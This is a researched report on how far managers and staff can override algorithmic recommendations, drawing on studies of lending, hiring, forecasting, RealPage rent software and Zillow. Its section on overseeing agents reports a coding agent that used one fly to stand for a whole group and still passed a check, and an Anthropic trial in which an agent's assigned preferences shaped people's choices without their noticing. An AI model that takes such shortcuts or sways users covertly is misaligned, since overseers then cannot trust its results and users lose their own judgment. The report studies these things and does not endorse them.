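Local discretion had better results at an American car lender that lent only through dealerships. Its headquarters set an interest rate for each loan, based on factors such as the borrower's credit risk and the loan size. A finance manager at the dealership then negotiated the final rate with the customer, up to two percentage points above the lender's, and the dealership usually kept the difference. Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, analysed 2.1 million approved applications from January 2009 onwards.

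Carmakers subsidised the rates on more than half of these loans, and dealers could hardly change those rates. On the rest, dealers changed the rate 60 percent of the time, raising it about twice as often as they lowered it. Phillips and colleagues estimate that these changes improved the lender's profit by about 11 percent.

The dealers seem to have used private information. They could hear whether a customer was eager to buy or insisted on a low rate, neither of which was in the lender's data. When a rate differed from what the recorded facts predicted, the difference helped explain whether the customer took the loan. Phillips and colleagues found no such pattern at an online lender that set all its rates centrally.

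Almost all of the gain came from the safest borrowers, whose rates the dealers raised. The dealers cut rates for the riskiest borrowers by an average of 0.9 percentage points, and the lender earned slightly less on those loans than it would have at its own rates. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the dealers gave too little weight to the risk of default because they did not bear it directly.

The dealers were overriding a price list rather than an AI, so Phillips and colleagues used the earlier loans to model how customers respond to rates, then calculated the most profitable rate for each loan in the final 12 months. They estimate that these rates would have earned 20 percent more than the dealers' actual rates. Adding the dealers' adjustments to the optimised rates raised the gain by less than one percentage point. In an article from Columbia Business School, Phillips concludes that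 salespeople's discretion adds a lot when the original prices are poor and much less when a firm has used its data well. Smith School of Business' *What Car Loans Can Teach Us About AI* describes a later comparison at Canadian dealerships, which also found that models judge customers' price sensitivity better than salespeople do, provided the lender has rich data.

The last step of the American calculation is the least certain, because it assumes that dealers would have adjusted the optimised rates in the same way as the old ones. Dealers who started from a better rate might have changed it less often, and only for customers they knew something about.

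### A lender that brought loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* describes a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that relied on loan officers from 2016 to 2020 and on an AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired new officers and gave them the final say. According to Chen and colleagues, the AI was rejecting so many applicants that the business could not grow. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer offset high risk with a high rate.

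The AI uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation.

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended denying 61 percent of them. On average, the officers lent ¥162,000 instead of the ¥127,000 the AI recommended, for 25 months instead of 17, and at an interest rate of 14.5 percent instead of 18.2 percent.

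Whether the officers earned more for the company than the AI on average depends on the interest rate used to calculate the AI's profit on loans it wanted to deny. In the December 2025 version of the study, Chen and colleagues used the rate the AI had suggested in case the company lent anyway. By that calculation, the officers earned about ¥500 less than the AI per ¥100,000 lent. But many of those rates were so high that borrowers might have refused them, and a company that denied the loans could have lent the money to somebody else. In their May 2026 slides, Chen and colleagues instead used the average rate on the previous month's loans, and the officers earned about ¥200 more than the AI.

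The differences between loans are more informative than the average. The table, based on the 2026 version, shows how much more or less the officers contributed to profit in certain circumstances.

| Circumstance | Difference per ¥100,000 lent |
|---|---|
| The borrower's family will support the borrower | +¥460 |
| The officer explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +¥440 |
| The officer writes long comments | +¥366 |
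| An existing client or an acquaintance referred the borrower | +¥219 |
| The officer discusses the prospects of the business | +¥215 |
| The officer lags behind colleagues in approvals | −¥700 |
| The officer and the borrower come from the same place | −¥998 |
| The borrower has loans from other lenders | −¥1,465 |

The soft information in the officers' comments included a son's willingness to help pay a borrower's interest, a pending court case in which the borrower was the plaintiff, and higher debt from a home renovation that was now finished. In the 2025 version, family support and explanations of lawsuits added significantly more when the officer was overriding a denial than when she agreed with the AI's recommendation to approve.

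The losses came partly from the officers' own interests. The company showed approvals in real time on a large screen, so everyone could see which officers were behind. Borrowers with several loans posed a different problem because the AI was better than the officers at weighing the extra figures, much like the algorithm that assessed complex car loans.

In July 2024, the company began to judge officers on the number of loans they approved and their default rate, with equal weight on each. The extra profit associated with family support then rose from about ¥200 to about ¥790 per ¥100,000. The loss on borrowers from the officer's home area shrank from about ¥1,570 to about ¥310, which could be chance. However, officers now did worse in the busiest hours, and those who lagged behind their colleagues lost more money than before. The pattern suggests that officers tried harder and got tired sooner,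 but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

Miao Liu of Boston College raised two objections in a discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper. The first is that the study understates the damage when an officer causes a default by lending too much. If the AI recommends lending ¥80,000, but the officer lends ¥200,000 and the borrower defaults, the study assumes that the borrower would also have defaulted on the smaller loan.

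Liu's second objection is that the study includes only loans that officers approved. If an officer hears good news about one applicant and bad news about another, she may approve the first and refuse the second, who is then missing from the data. Liu expects this to make soft information look more valuable than it is. He asks what share of applications the AI approved but officers refused. He would not be very concerned if the share were below 5 percent, but at 20 to 30 percent he thinks the results would need much stronger caveats.

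Chen and colleagues ran two checks that bear on the first objection. One looked only at loans that did not default, and the other changed the assumption about how much the borrower would have drawn under the AI's credit limit. Home ties and pressure from colleagues remained clearly harmful in both, while most of the soft-information effects became smaller and less certain. The study's evidence that favouritism and approval targets make overrides worse is therefore stronger than its evidence that any particular kind of soft information improves them.

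### Hiring tests and shift schedules

Hiring managers also did worse when they overruled a recommendation more often. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the score but could hire whomever they preferred. The records from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

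Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of those who had left did so within 99 days, and the firms spent the first weeks training them. The test was crude but informative. Among workers who had left, those with a green score had stayed 12 days longer than those with a yellow one, who had stayed 18 days longer than those with a red one.

The study counts an "exception" when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one remains unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one remains unhired. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar scores. Their workers should have been better if managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter tenure in exchange for faster work, because exceptions were not associated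 with higher hourly output at the firms that measured it.

The main weakness is that the records do not include job offers. Suppose a manager offers a job to three green applicants, they all turn it down, and she hires a yellow applicant instead. The log then contains an exception, although she followed the test. A firm with low pay or a bad reputation would have many such cases, and its workers would probably also leave early. Hoffman and colleagues try to limit this problem but can't eliminate it.

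The result is also an average, so although it suggests that many exceptions came from bias or error, some managers may have had good reasons for theirs. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, by contrast, participants followed a biased AI too readily. The managers in this study had chosen workers by their own judgment before the test was introduced, and they may have trusted that judgment more than people recruited online for an unfamiliar task trusted theirs.

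Evidence on changes to shift schedules is scarcer. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022), in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, treat schedules together with the demand forecasts behind them, and it is hard to tell from a log which of the two a manager disagreed with. If the system schedules four cashiers for Saturday and the manager adds a fifth, she may expect more customers than the system forecast, or she may agree with the forecast but know that one of the four is new and slow. Saturday's sales can show whether she was right to expect more customers, but they can't confirm her judgment of the cashier.

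Swapping workers is even harder to evaluate. If the warehouse manager replaces one of the two trainees on the night shift with an experienced worker, headcount and the wage bill may barely change, and the benefit, an avoided accident, won't appear in any log.

### Bread, groceries and other orders

The largest override records for orders concern forecasts of how much customers will buy. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* summarises a 2022 study by Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl of 30 million AI forecasts at a large European grocery retailer. Planners adjusted about 5 percent of them, or roughly 1.5 million. According to KLU, only half of the adjustments improved the forecast. Planners often corrected for the weather or a discount that the forecast already included.

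Planners can have useful private information and still not know what information the AI has. A planner may know that Saturday will be hot, which matters for ice cream sales, but if her screen shows only the final number, she can't tell whether the AI had the same information.

More accurate forecasts were worse for the business at a bakery company, as they were at the car-parts chain. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) covers more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions made there over 69 months. Staff soon came to rely on the AI's forecasts and errors fell, and errors rose when people overrode the AI. But because the forecasts were meant to avoid overproduction, they shrank over time, and sales fell too.

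A bakery's sales figures can help cause such a decline. Suppose 100 customers each want a roll, but the shop bakes 80 and sells out by three o'clock. The log shows a forecast of 80 and sales of 80, so the forecast looks perfect. If the baker overrides it and bakes 110, she sells 20 more rolls, but the log shows an error of 10 because she baked 110 and sold 100.

Two of the same researchers also studied why bakers overrule the AI. *When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025) combines almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain with interviews. The researchers found that bakers overruled the AI deliberately, using what they could see, smell or feel and what they knew about the local situation. The bakers also had motives that had little to do with efficiency but were central to their craft. For example, a baker might refuse to open the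 shop with half-empty shelves, even if filling them means throwing bread away. The company may disagree with her, but it would be wrong to treat her override as a failed sales forecast.

Sometimes the system leaves out a cost that the reviewer bears. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a 2010 study by van Donselaar and colleagues as one of several in which researchers learned why users departed from an algorithm's recommendations and then improved the algorithm. For instance, a store manager might move part of Friday's order to Wednesday because her staff are too busy on Fridays to fill shelves. If she does this every week, the model owner can add the cost of shelf-filling to the system so that she no longer needs to override it.

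Outside pressure can also lead people to override. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at a large retailer whose managers could override a model that planned what stores should stock. The managers improved its forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain, but made them worse when they gave in to the owners of independent stores. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that these owners were careful with their cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. The managers apparently didn't have enough backing to tell an owner that the model was right.

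None of these studies covers the choice of a supplier, and comparable evidence on that decision is hard to find. The results for orders may not apply to supplier choices. A bakery learns every evening whether it made too much bread, whereas a buyer who rejects the recommended supplier may wait a year to see whether her own choice delivers reliably, and she will never find out how the rejected supplier would have done.

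### Why the logs can mislead

The override rates in these records vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The table also includes the car-parts buyers described by George Mason University.

| Record | What counts as an override | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zara's own stores | A weekly price that differs from the recommendation | 39% |
| Zara's franchises | The same | 54% |
| Car dealerships | A changed interest rate on an unsubsidised loan | 60% |
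| Car-parts buyers | Keeping a product that the tool flagged for removal | Over 50% |
| Grocery planners | An adjusted sales forecast | About 5% |

The small-business lender's 61 percent does not belong in this table because it is a share of approved loans. Suppose the AI recommends approving 100 applications, and the officers approve all of them plus another 156 that it recommended denying. Overrides then make up 61 percent of approved loans. If the AI recommended denying 200 applications in total, the officers overrode 78 percent of its denials. If it recommended denying 2,000, they overrode only 8 percent. The published figure fits both cases, so it does not show how often officers overrule the AI's denials.

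Logs can also make good overrides look bad, because people choose which cases to override. Suppose a bakery's forecast is off by 5 loaves on an ordinary day and by 40 on the day of a street festival. The baker accepts the forecast on ordinary days but replaces it on festival days with her own, which is off by 20. A manager who compares only the errors of 5 and 20 may conclude that her overrides make forecasts worse, when they actually reduce the festival-day error from 40 loaves to 20.

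Firms can also read too much into a good record on a few overrides. A loan officer might override ten denials a year, all for customers she has known for a decade, and never have a default. The bank shouldn't conclude from this that she should be allowed a hundred, because she would soon run out of customers she knows that well.

The bakery can avoid the first mistake by comparing both forecasts with the same day's sales, as long as it did not sell out. A firm cannot do this with a log of prices or loans. Zara, for example, knows how many coats it sold at the manager's price but not how many it would have sold at the recommended price. Chen et al. and Phillips et al. therefore had to estimate the missing outcomes, and the sign of the result for the Chinese lender depended on one assumption.

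A recorded acceptance is even harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have studied the case and agreed, disagreed but accepted anyway, or clicked without reading. When a Zara manager accepted a price, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not tell whether she already had that price in mind or had given up a different one. They also note that managers who rely on the algorithm instead of their own judgment in effect remove themselves from the decision. The franchise managers who accepted more recommendations when they had more prices to set may have done this.

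At the grocery retailer, planners left about 28.5 million forecasts unchanged. Looking at each one for ten seconds would have taken about 79,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. Planners probably never saw most of these forecasts, and making them look would have wasted money, but the retailer can't count the unchanged forecasts as decisions that a person reviewed.

People can also influence decisions at a point the log does not cover. To protect customers from discrimination, several American banks stopped letting car dealers choose the interest rate and paid them a fixed percentage of the loan instead. Jiang, Wei and colleagues found that these banks' rates fell for customers with low credit scores and rose for those with high scores. Yet the banks lost market share among the customers whose loans had become cheaper and gained it among those who had to pay more. Customers choosing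 for themselves would normally have moved towards the cheaper loans, so the dealers must have strongly influenced which bank they used, even though the banks' own records would contain no overrides.

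## What managers and staff report about their power to disagree

Researchers can interview or survey managers, or observe them at work for months, to learn whether a manager who accepted a price agreed with it or felt unable to refuse. Surveys reach thousands of managers, but the large ones have mostly covered which systems firms use and what worries people about them. Workplace studies cover only one or two firms, but they can show whether a person's judgment or a system's recommendation prevails when the two differ.

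### The OECD's survey of managers

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed one mid-level manager at each of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Algorithmic management means using software for all or part of a manager's work, such as planning shifts or setting targets. In the United States, 90 percent of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. These figures include software that does not use AI, such as programs that assign shifts by fixed rules.

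Managers who used the tools then said whether they had observed certain problems at work. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD brief on the same survey, reports that 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision and 27 percent said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations.

Both problems make it harder to overrule a system. A manager who can't follow the logic has less information to judge a recommendation, and one who doesn't know who will be held responsible for a mistake can't tell what she risks by accepting or refusing it. The 27 percent may understate how many managers can't follow the logic, because someone who has never tried to trace a recommendation may not have noticed that she can't.

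The brief reports no question about whether managers may depart from a recommendation. The closest result is that 60 percent of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, which the OECD attributes partly to greater autonomy in making them. This autonomy may not include the power to overrule the software. A shift manager who no longer has to phone the regional office for staffing figures is more independent of the office, even if she can't change the roster that the software produces.

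Nearly 90 percent of managers said their firm had at least one measure to govern the tools, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. Guidelines might give managers the right to overrule the software, but the answers don't show how many firms' guidelines do. Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, objects that firms mainly consulted managers.

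### Surveys on who makes the final decision

Resume Builder, a company that offers résumé services, polled 1,342 American managers, and three in five said they relied on AI for decisions about the people who report to them. WorkLife's *Most managers use AI for their top personnel decisions* reports that 78 percent used it to determine raises and 64 percent used it for dismissals. These shares presumably refer only to the managers who used AI, since both are larger than three in five. About one in five frequently let AI make the final decision without human input.

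This is weak evidence because it comes from a company with a commercial interest in publicity about hiring and careers. It also measures what managers let happen rather than what they are allowed to do. A manager who lets the software set raises may have full authority to change them. The other four-fifths may include people who approve whatever the software recommends and count that as human input.

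No university or research institute appears to have asked a representative sample of managers in 2025 or 2026 whether they may overrule AI and whether they do. A useful survey would need both questions, and a third about whether they had ever disagreed with a recommendation. Suppose 90 of 100 managers say they may overrule the system, but only 20 have ever disagreed with it, and 5 of those 20 overrode it. The first figure alone would suggest almost complete freedom, but most managers have never tested that freedom, and three-quarters of those who disagreed followed the recommendation anyway.

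Surveys give very different figures even on the simpler question of how common algorithmic management is. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, compares surveys from 2024 in which 42.3 percent of EU workers were affected by algorithmic management but only 14.5 percent of firms used it. The surveys used different wording, and an employer with thousands of workers counts as only one firm in the second figure.

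Workers directed by the software tend to report less freedom. In a Swedish survey of warehouse workers published by the think tank FEPS, those under more algorithmic control felt less autonomy and less trust between themselves and their employer. But a worker whom the software sends from shelf to shelf has a different role from a shift manager who reviews its roster, so the same kind of software may have increased autonomy for the managers the OECD surveyed while reducing it for their staff.

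### The sales manager who could not hire his intern

In 2018, a consumer-goods company with almost 200,000 employees began using AI in selecting graduate trainees in Europe, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 places. Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019), who call the company MultiCo in *Hiring Algorithms*, observed the work around the system for 726 hours over seven months and interviewed candidates, recruiters and data scientists.

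Candidates played computer games meant to measure traits such as assertiveness. A model compared their results with those of top-performing employees and gave each candidate a percentage match score. The human resources (HR) team chose to keep a "human in the loop" at every step. Recruiters rejected candidates after the games, HR staff assessed the video interviews, and managers ran the last two rounds and chose whom to hire.

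A sales manager could not hire his own intern, who had scored 30 percent, even though he had watched the intern succeed in the job. He argued that human assessment should come first, but the HR team replied that the process had to be consistent. The human in the loop at that step was a recruiter, while the sales manager had the private information about the intern.

Recruiters had more discretion. The data scientists had calculated a fixed cutoff score below which the HR team would reject candidates, but recruiters soon adjusted it. They could insist on 85 percent for a popular management programme in Germany, but had to be less strict for a British programme that attracted fewer applicants. They also let through candidates who missed the cutoff by one point. The HR manager worried about fairness and asked the data scientists for new cutoffs that would stay fixed for a whole recruitment cycle,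 which would have reduced the recruiters' discretion.

So the people who set and applied the threshold controlled which candidates the managers could choose from. This was not entirely new, because MultiCo had used standardised online tests before. Some managers responded by looking for qualities they thought the AI ignored, such as whether a candidate let others speak. They could still influence the choice among candidates who reached them, but they could not bring back anyone a recruiter had rejected.

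The HR team rarely saw candidates whose scores would have led the system to reject them, but one in Spain reached the final round without being screened by the algorithm because recruiters had not all started using it at the same time. He received an offer. Human assessors had also turned down candidates with match scores of 92 percent. The HR manager took the mismatch as a sign that the AI might not work, while the manager in charge of the data scientists suspected that the human assessors were at fault.

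One good candidate can't settle that argument, and neither can the assessors' rejections, since the company was partly testing the managers' judgment. The data scientists' manager also complained that the recruiters' inconsistent use of the algorithm had spoiled her data. A model owner who needs clean comparisons has a reason to discourage exceptions, even those a recruiter may see as corrections.

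Model owners do not always win such disputes. *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), follows developers who built a hiring system and wanted to exclude recruitment experts' knowledge. They alternated between excluding and including it, and ended up combining the two approaches. Experts who help decide what goes into a model can influence thousands of recommendations without overriding any.

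### Fashion buyers who kept the decision

The experts kept more control at an online clothing retailer that Valentine and Hinds (2021) call AlgoCo in *“Rolling Up the Leaf Node” To New Levels of Analysis*. Observation began there in 2017. About 100 data scientists worked in their own department, whose head reported directly to the chief executive. More than 200 people worked in the department that bought the clothes.

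*The Algorithm and the Org Chart*, a later paper on AlgoCo, explains how the buyers used a new planning algorithm. A denim buyer who needed, say, 20,000 items for the next season entered that number and any conditions, such as a requirement that 10 percent be red. Within seconds she received a list of styles and quantities. The screen also showed forecasts such as the "keep rate", the share of customers who buy an item after the company sends it to them. She could change the conditions, compare plans and choose one.

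The data scientists tested the buyers' conditions rather than arguing with them. "Let's put it in and see," one would say, and the buyer would find out how her condition changed the forecast. Suppose requiring 10 percent red lowers the forecast keep rate from 62 to 60 percent. If the company sends out each of the 20,000 items once, the buyer now knows that her preference may mean 400 fewer sales. She can still insist on red, but she has to justify a loss that nobody could see before.

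Showing a buyer the loss that the algorithm predicts from her choice helps if her preference is only a habit. It is less fair to a buyer who knows that red is about to come into fashion, because the algorithm forecasts from past sales and will show her good idea as a loss. Both buyers keep their formal authority, but the second now has to defend her private information against a precise number.

Before AlgoCo had the algorithm, its data scientists wanted to reorganise the women's department by customers' age, which predicted the keep rate best. The buyers' side preferred to divide it by price and got its way. Once the buyers had the algorithm, the planners lost influence. They had used spreadsheets to work out the financial effects of the buyers' choices, but by the end of the study buyers were making plans with the algorithm in meetings that no planner attended. The planners said they were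 busier than ever, partly with technical work on the company's data, so a survey about workload would not have shown their loss of influence.

The data scientists also found that the algorithm forecast better results when it planned for a whole team instead of one buyer at a time. They proposed trying this with the plus-size clothing team, and its manager agreed. Buyers would review a joint plan and no longer have individual purchasing targets. A denim buyer could still give her view in the group but would have no plan of her own to change. A year later, the company had not yet reorganised the department.

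The outcomes at MultiCo and AlgoCo probably differed in large part because the systems came in at different stages of the work. MultiCo's managers met only the candidates who had passed the screening, while AlgoCo's buyers set the conditions before the algorithm produced anything. AlgoCo was also a favourable case, because the researchers chose it for its record of introducing algorithms successfully and its data scientists had designed the tool with the buyers.

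### What checking an agent takes in a laboratory

Both companies' systems predate today's AI agents. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, examines what it takes to oversee these agents. The fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory rather than an ordinary firm. The researchers there were testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so checking the agents' work was their job, and they did not have to keep up with customers or sales targets.

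In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its answer was close enough to the correct one to pass. The team discovered only by reviewing the agent's steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to be typical.

The same shortcut could mislead a purchasing manager. Suppose an agent estimates a supplier's average delay from its largest order alone. In the first quarter, the supplier's five orders arrive 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 days late, and the largest is three days late, so the estimate is correct. In the next quarter, the largest order arrives on time and the other four arrive ten days late. The agent reports no delay, although the average is eight days. A manager who had checked only the first quarter's result would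 have trusted the method.

Checking an AI system's steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Few managers would spend that long on a routine recommendation.

A specialist can sometimes find a quicker check. One researcher plotted the movement of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, he knew at once that something had gone wrong. But the plot could still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen when data move between two programming languages. Experts therefore also need to know which errors their checks will miss.

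Passi and Singh conclude that users can intervene effectively only if they know the agent's limits, can see what it is doing and have enough control over it. They want firms to specify who may stop an agent or make it repeat a task, and to give those people time and training. A laboratory study can't show how often employees lack these things, but a manager with less time and no known answer to check against will probably find the work harder than these researchers did.

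### Why people's own accounts are weak evidence

If MultiCo had surveyed its staff, the HR team could truthfully have said that people made the decisions at every step, and the sales manager could truthfully have said that he could not overrule the AI. The result would have depended on whom the company asked, and an average of their answers would not have accurately described either job.

People also misjudge how much a system has influenced them. In the Anthropic trial, about half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, although most of their analytical choices had followed the preferences randomly assigned to the agent. Such people would sincerely say in a survey that they decide for themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists common wrong assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human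 judgment, that operators have the authority to decide, and that they have suitable means to override the system.

Employees who do notice the pressure may keep quiet about it. Suppose a bank asks its loan officers whether they feel free to reject the credit model's advice. An officer who says "no" may seem to be criticising the executive who bought the system, or admitting that she has approved decisions she thought were wrong. "Yes" is safer, especially if her manager will see her answer. Managers who answer for their whole firm, as in the OECD survey, may also want to make the firm look well run.

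Managers may also understate their power to disagree. A manager may remember one bitter, failed attempt to overrule the system better than the fifty times she changed a recommendation without trouble. Firms often can't check either kind of account against their records. In People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, Kaan Esendemir, who designs AI systems for companies, says that firms usually record the final outcome of an override but do not always track the disagreement itself.

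Asking people about a particular recent case is better than asking whether they feel free to disagree in general. A firm can also protect those who answer by having them secretly toss a coin first. Suppose it asks 200 employees whether they accepted a recommendation last month that they believed was wrong. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" is true. If 130 people say "yes", about 100 of them did so because of the coin. That leaves 30 of the roughly 100 who answered honestly, or about 30 percent.

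The coin flip makes the estimate less precise. With 200 employees, the true share could plausibly lie between about 17 and 43 percent, and for a team of ten the method is useless. It also can't detect employees who accepted a wrong recommendation because they believed it was right.

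## Documented cases in pricing, staffing and purchasing

Court papers and newspaper investigations sometimes include a firm's training material, internal messages or software settings, so they can show things that surveys miss. But they cover an unusual selection of firms. A case becomes public when somebody sues, a regulator investigates or employees talk to a journalist, and nobody has a reason to do so when a store manager changes a price without trouble. Such cases can show how people lose the power to refuse a recommendation, but not how often. Much of the detail also comes from one side of a dispute.

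### What it took to reject a rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. It estimates that it has at least 80 percent of the American market for such software. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and several states sued it under competition law for using landlords' confidential lease data to recommend rents to their competitors. The amended complaint, published in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), also describes what an employee had to do to reject a recommended rent.

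Every morning, RealPage's YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, recommended a rent for each floor plan in a building. The property manager could accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter another. She could accept all the recommendations at once, but she had to reject them one at a time and write a "specific business commentary" for each. RealPage told managers that the reason had to be something the model could not account for, such as construction nearby or renovations in the building, and not merely a preference for another price.

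Her reasons then went to a RealPage pricing adviser or, at some landlords, to an in-house manager whom RealPage had trained and certified. If the adviser disagreed with her, the dispute went to the landlord's regional manager, who was usually her boss. If her building has ten floor plans and she disagrees with eight of the recommendations, she can accept all ten in a moment, or she can write eight explanations by 9:30 in the morning and perhaps defend them to her boss. She therefore has to be more certain that a recommendation is wrong before overriding it is worth the trouble.

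Asking managers for a reason based on information the model could not have is reasonable, but the rule left little room for a manager who thought the model had made a mistake with data it already had. She could not easily check for such a mistake because the software used competitors' confidential leases, most of which she could not see.

A landlord's targets could also weaken a property manager's case for overruling the rent recommended by RealPage's software. Landlords who used RealPage's advisers agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to align leasing agents' commissions with that goal. Suppose a 100-apartment building fills 95 apartments at $2,000 a month, taking in $190,000, or 92 at $2,100, taking in $193,200. A manager might want the lower rent because three more families would have a home, or because empty apartments attract burglars, but the higher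 rent does better on the agreed measure.

Landlords could also set the software to accept its recommendations automatically. By default, this feature approved changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, so a $2,000 rent could rise by $60 in a day or $160 in a week without anyone approving it. Landlords could change the limits or switch the feature off. RealPage trained its advisers to suggest that reluctant landlords switch it on with limits of zero, so that it approved no changes. After that, the adviser only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. A landlord could hand over its pricing this way without making one clear decision to do so, much as Sidney describes in his account of authority drift.

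### RealPage's defence

RealPage says its customers set their own rents and "always have 100% discretion" to accept or reject its recommendations. It also denies that anyone is punished for declining them. According to the property news site Inman (2024), the company added that the software recommends cuts as well as increases, and that customers accept its recommendations less often than the press had reported.

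The government's figures partly support RealPage. If a rent within 1 percent of the recommendation counts as an acceptance, landlords accepted between 40 and 50 percent of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. They departed from the rest, so managers could refuse. The government points out that nearly 60 percent of rents were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent. By RealPage's measure, a manager who charges $1,970 instead of the recommended $2,000 has rejected the recommendation, although the difference is only 1.5 percent.

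None of these percentages measures the software's influence. If yesterday's rent was $1,960, the manager might have charged $1,970 today without seeing any recommendation.

RealPage and the government may both be right about the freedom to refuse recommendations, because they are largely describing different people. The landlord was RealPage's customer and could reject any recommendation. The property manager was the landlord's employee and had to get a refusal past an adviser and perhaps her own boss. Some landlords wanted this check, and one agreed with RealPage that the advisers were useful for stopping property managers from acting on emotion.

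### The settlement and California's law

RealPage and the Justice Department settled in November 2025. The company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would restrict the use of competitors' confidential data and change how the software handles a rejected recommendation.

| What the government described | What the settlement requires |
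|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance with preset limits | Each user must set the limits |
| Extra steps to reject a rent | No feature may prohibit, discourage or impede a rejection |
| Advisers who push for acceptance | RealPage may not reward customers for accepting, or its own staff for getting them to accept |

A federal judge approved the Department of Justice's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The local broadcaster WSOC-TV confirmed with North Carolina's attorney general that the state's separate case against RealPage was still active then. Under the federal settlement, a monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts seven years unless the government ends it after four (Department of Justice, 2025, *Competitive Impact Statement*).

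The settlement gives property managers limited protection. Advisers may still discuss rents with individual customers, using public data or the customer's own. Landlords may still keep records of why their staff rejected a price. The judgment binds RealPage, so it does not stop a landlord from telling its own managers to accept every recommendation or from questioning them about each override. In July 2026, the government proposed a similar judgment for one landlord, Willow Bridge. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar Willow Bridge from using another company's pricing software that required or paid it to accept recommended rents. This restriction would also protect the landlord's freedom to reject recommended rents, rather than its employees' freedom to do so.

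California's Assembly Bill 325, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to all industries. It covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. Anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm breaks the law by coercing another person to adopt the price it recommends.

The law does not define coercion, so courts may have to decide, for example, whether a vendor coerces a customer by complaining to the boss of every manager who rejects a price. The rule on coercion does not apply to a retailer whose pricing system uses only the retailer's own sales data, however hard the retailer makes it for staff to override a price.

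### The number that Zillow's analysts could not change

In 2021, the American property website Zillow was buying thousands of homes to repair and resell through its Zillow Offers business. Software estimated what each home would sell for, and pricing analysts checked and adjusted the estimate. Zillow closed the business that November, and the case became a well-known example of relying too much on an algorithm. Former employees give a different account in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the investor Jeremy Jaeger filed on behalf of shareholders who accused Zillow of misleading them.

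By spring 2021, Zillow was behind its home-buying target because house prices were rising quickly and its offers were too low. It started "Project Ketchup", a pun on catching up with its competitor Opendoor. Zillow began adding money to many offers after its analysts had priced the homes. One former analyst said he could change other values in the pricing spreadsheet but not the added amount. He remembered pricing a home at $800,000 and seeing $75,000 added. He said the additions affected about 10 percent of offers at first and 90 percent by September.

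Even a smaller add-on could exceed the profit Zillow sought on a home. According to a Wall Street Journal report that the shareholders quote, Zillow wanted to make no more than 2 percent on the resale of a home, and one type of add-on could be as much as 7 percent. If an analyst's $400,000 offer leaves an expected profit of $8,000, a 7 percent add-on raises the offer by $28,000 and turns the profit into a $20,000 loss, unless house prices rise enough before the resale.

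The analysts had information about the homes and good reason to object. Zillow assessed the former analyst partly on the accuracy of his valuations, and he said the add-ons hurt his results. He told his manager, who did not follow up. Other analysts complained in a company chat channel to the machine-learning team, which insisted that the amounts were correct. The analysts seem to have faced little penalty for objecting, but their objections had no effect on the offers. They still had the job of pricing homes, but Zillow had taken away their control over the offer by fixing one value in a spreadsheet.

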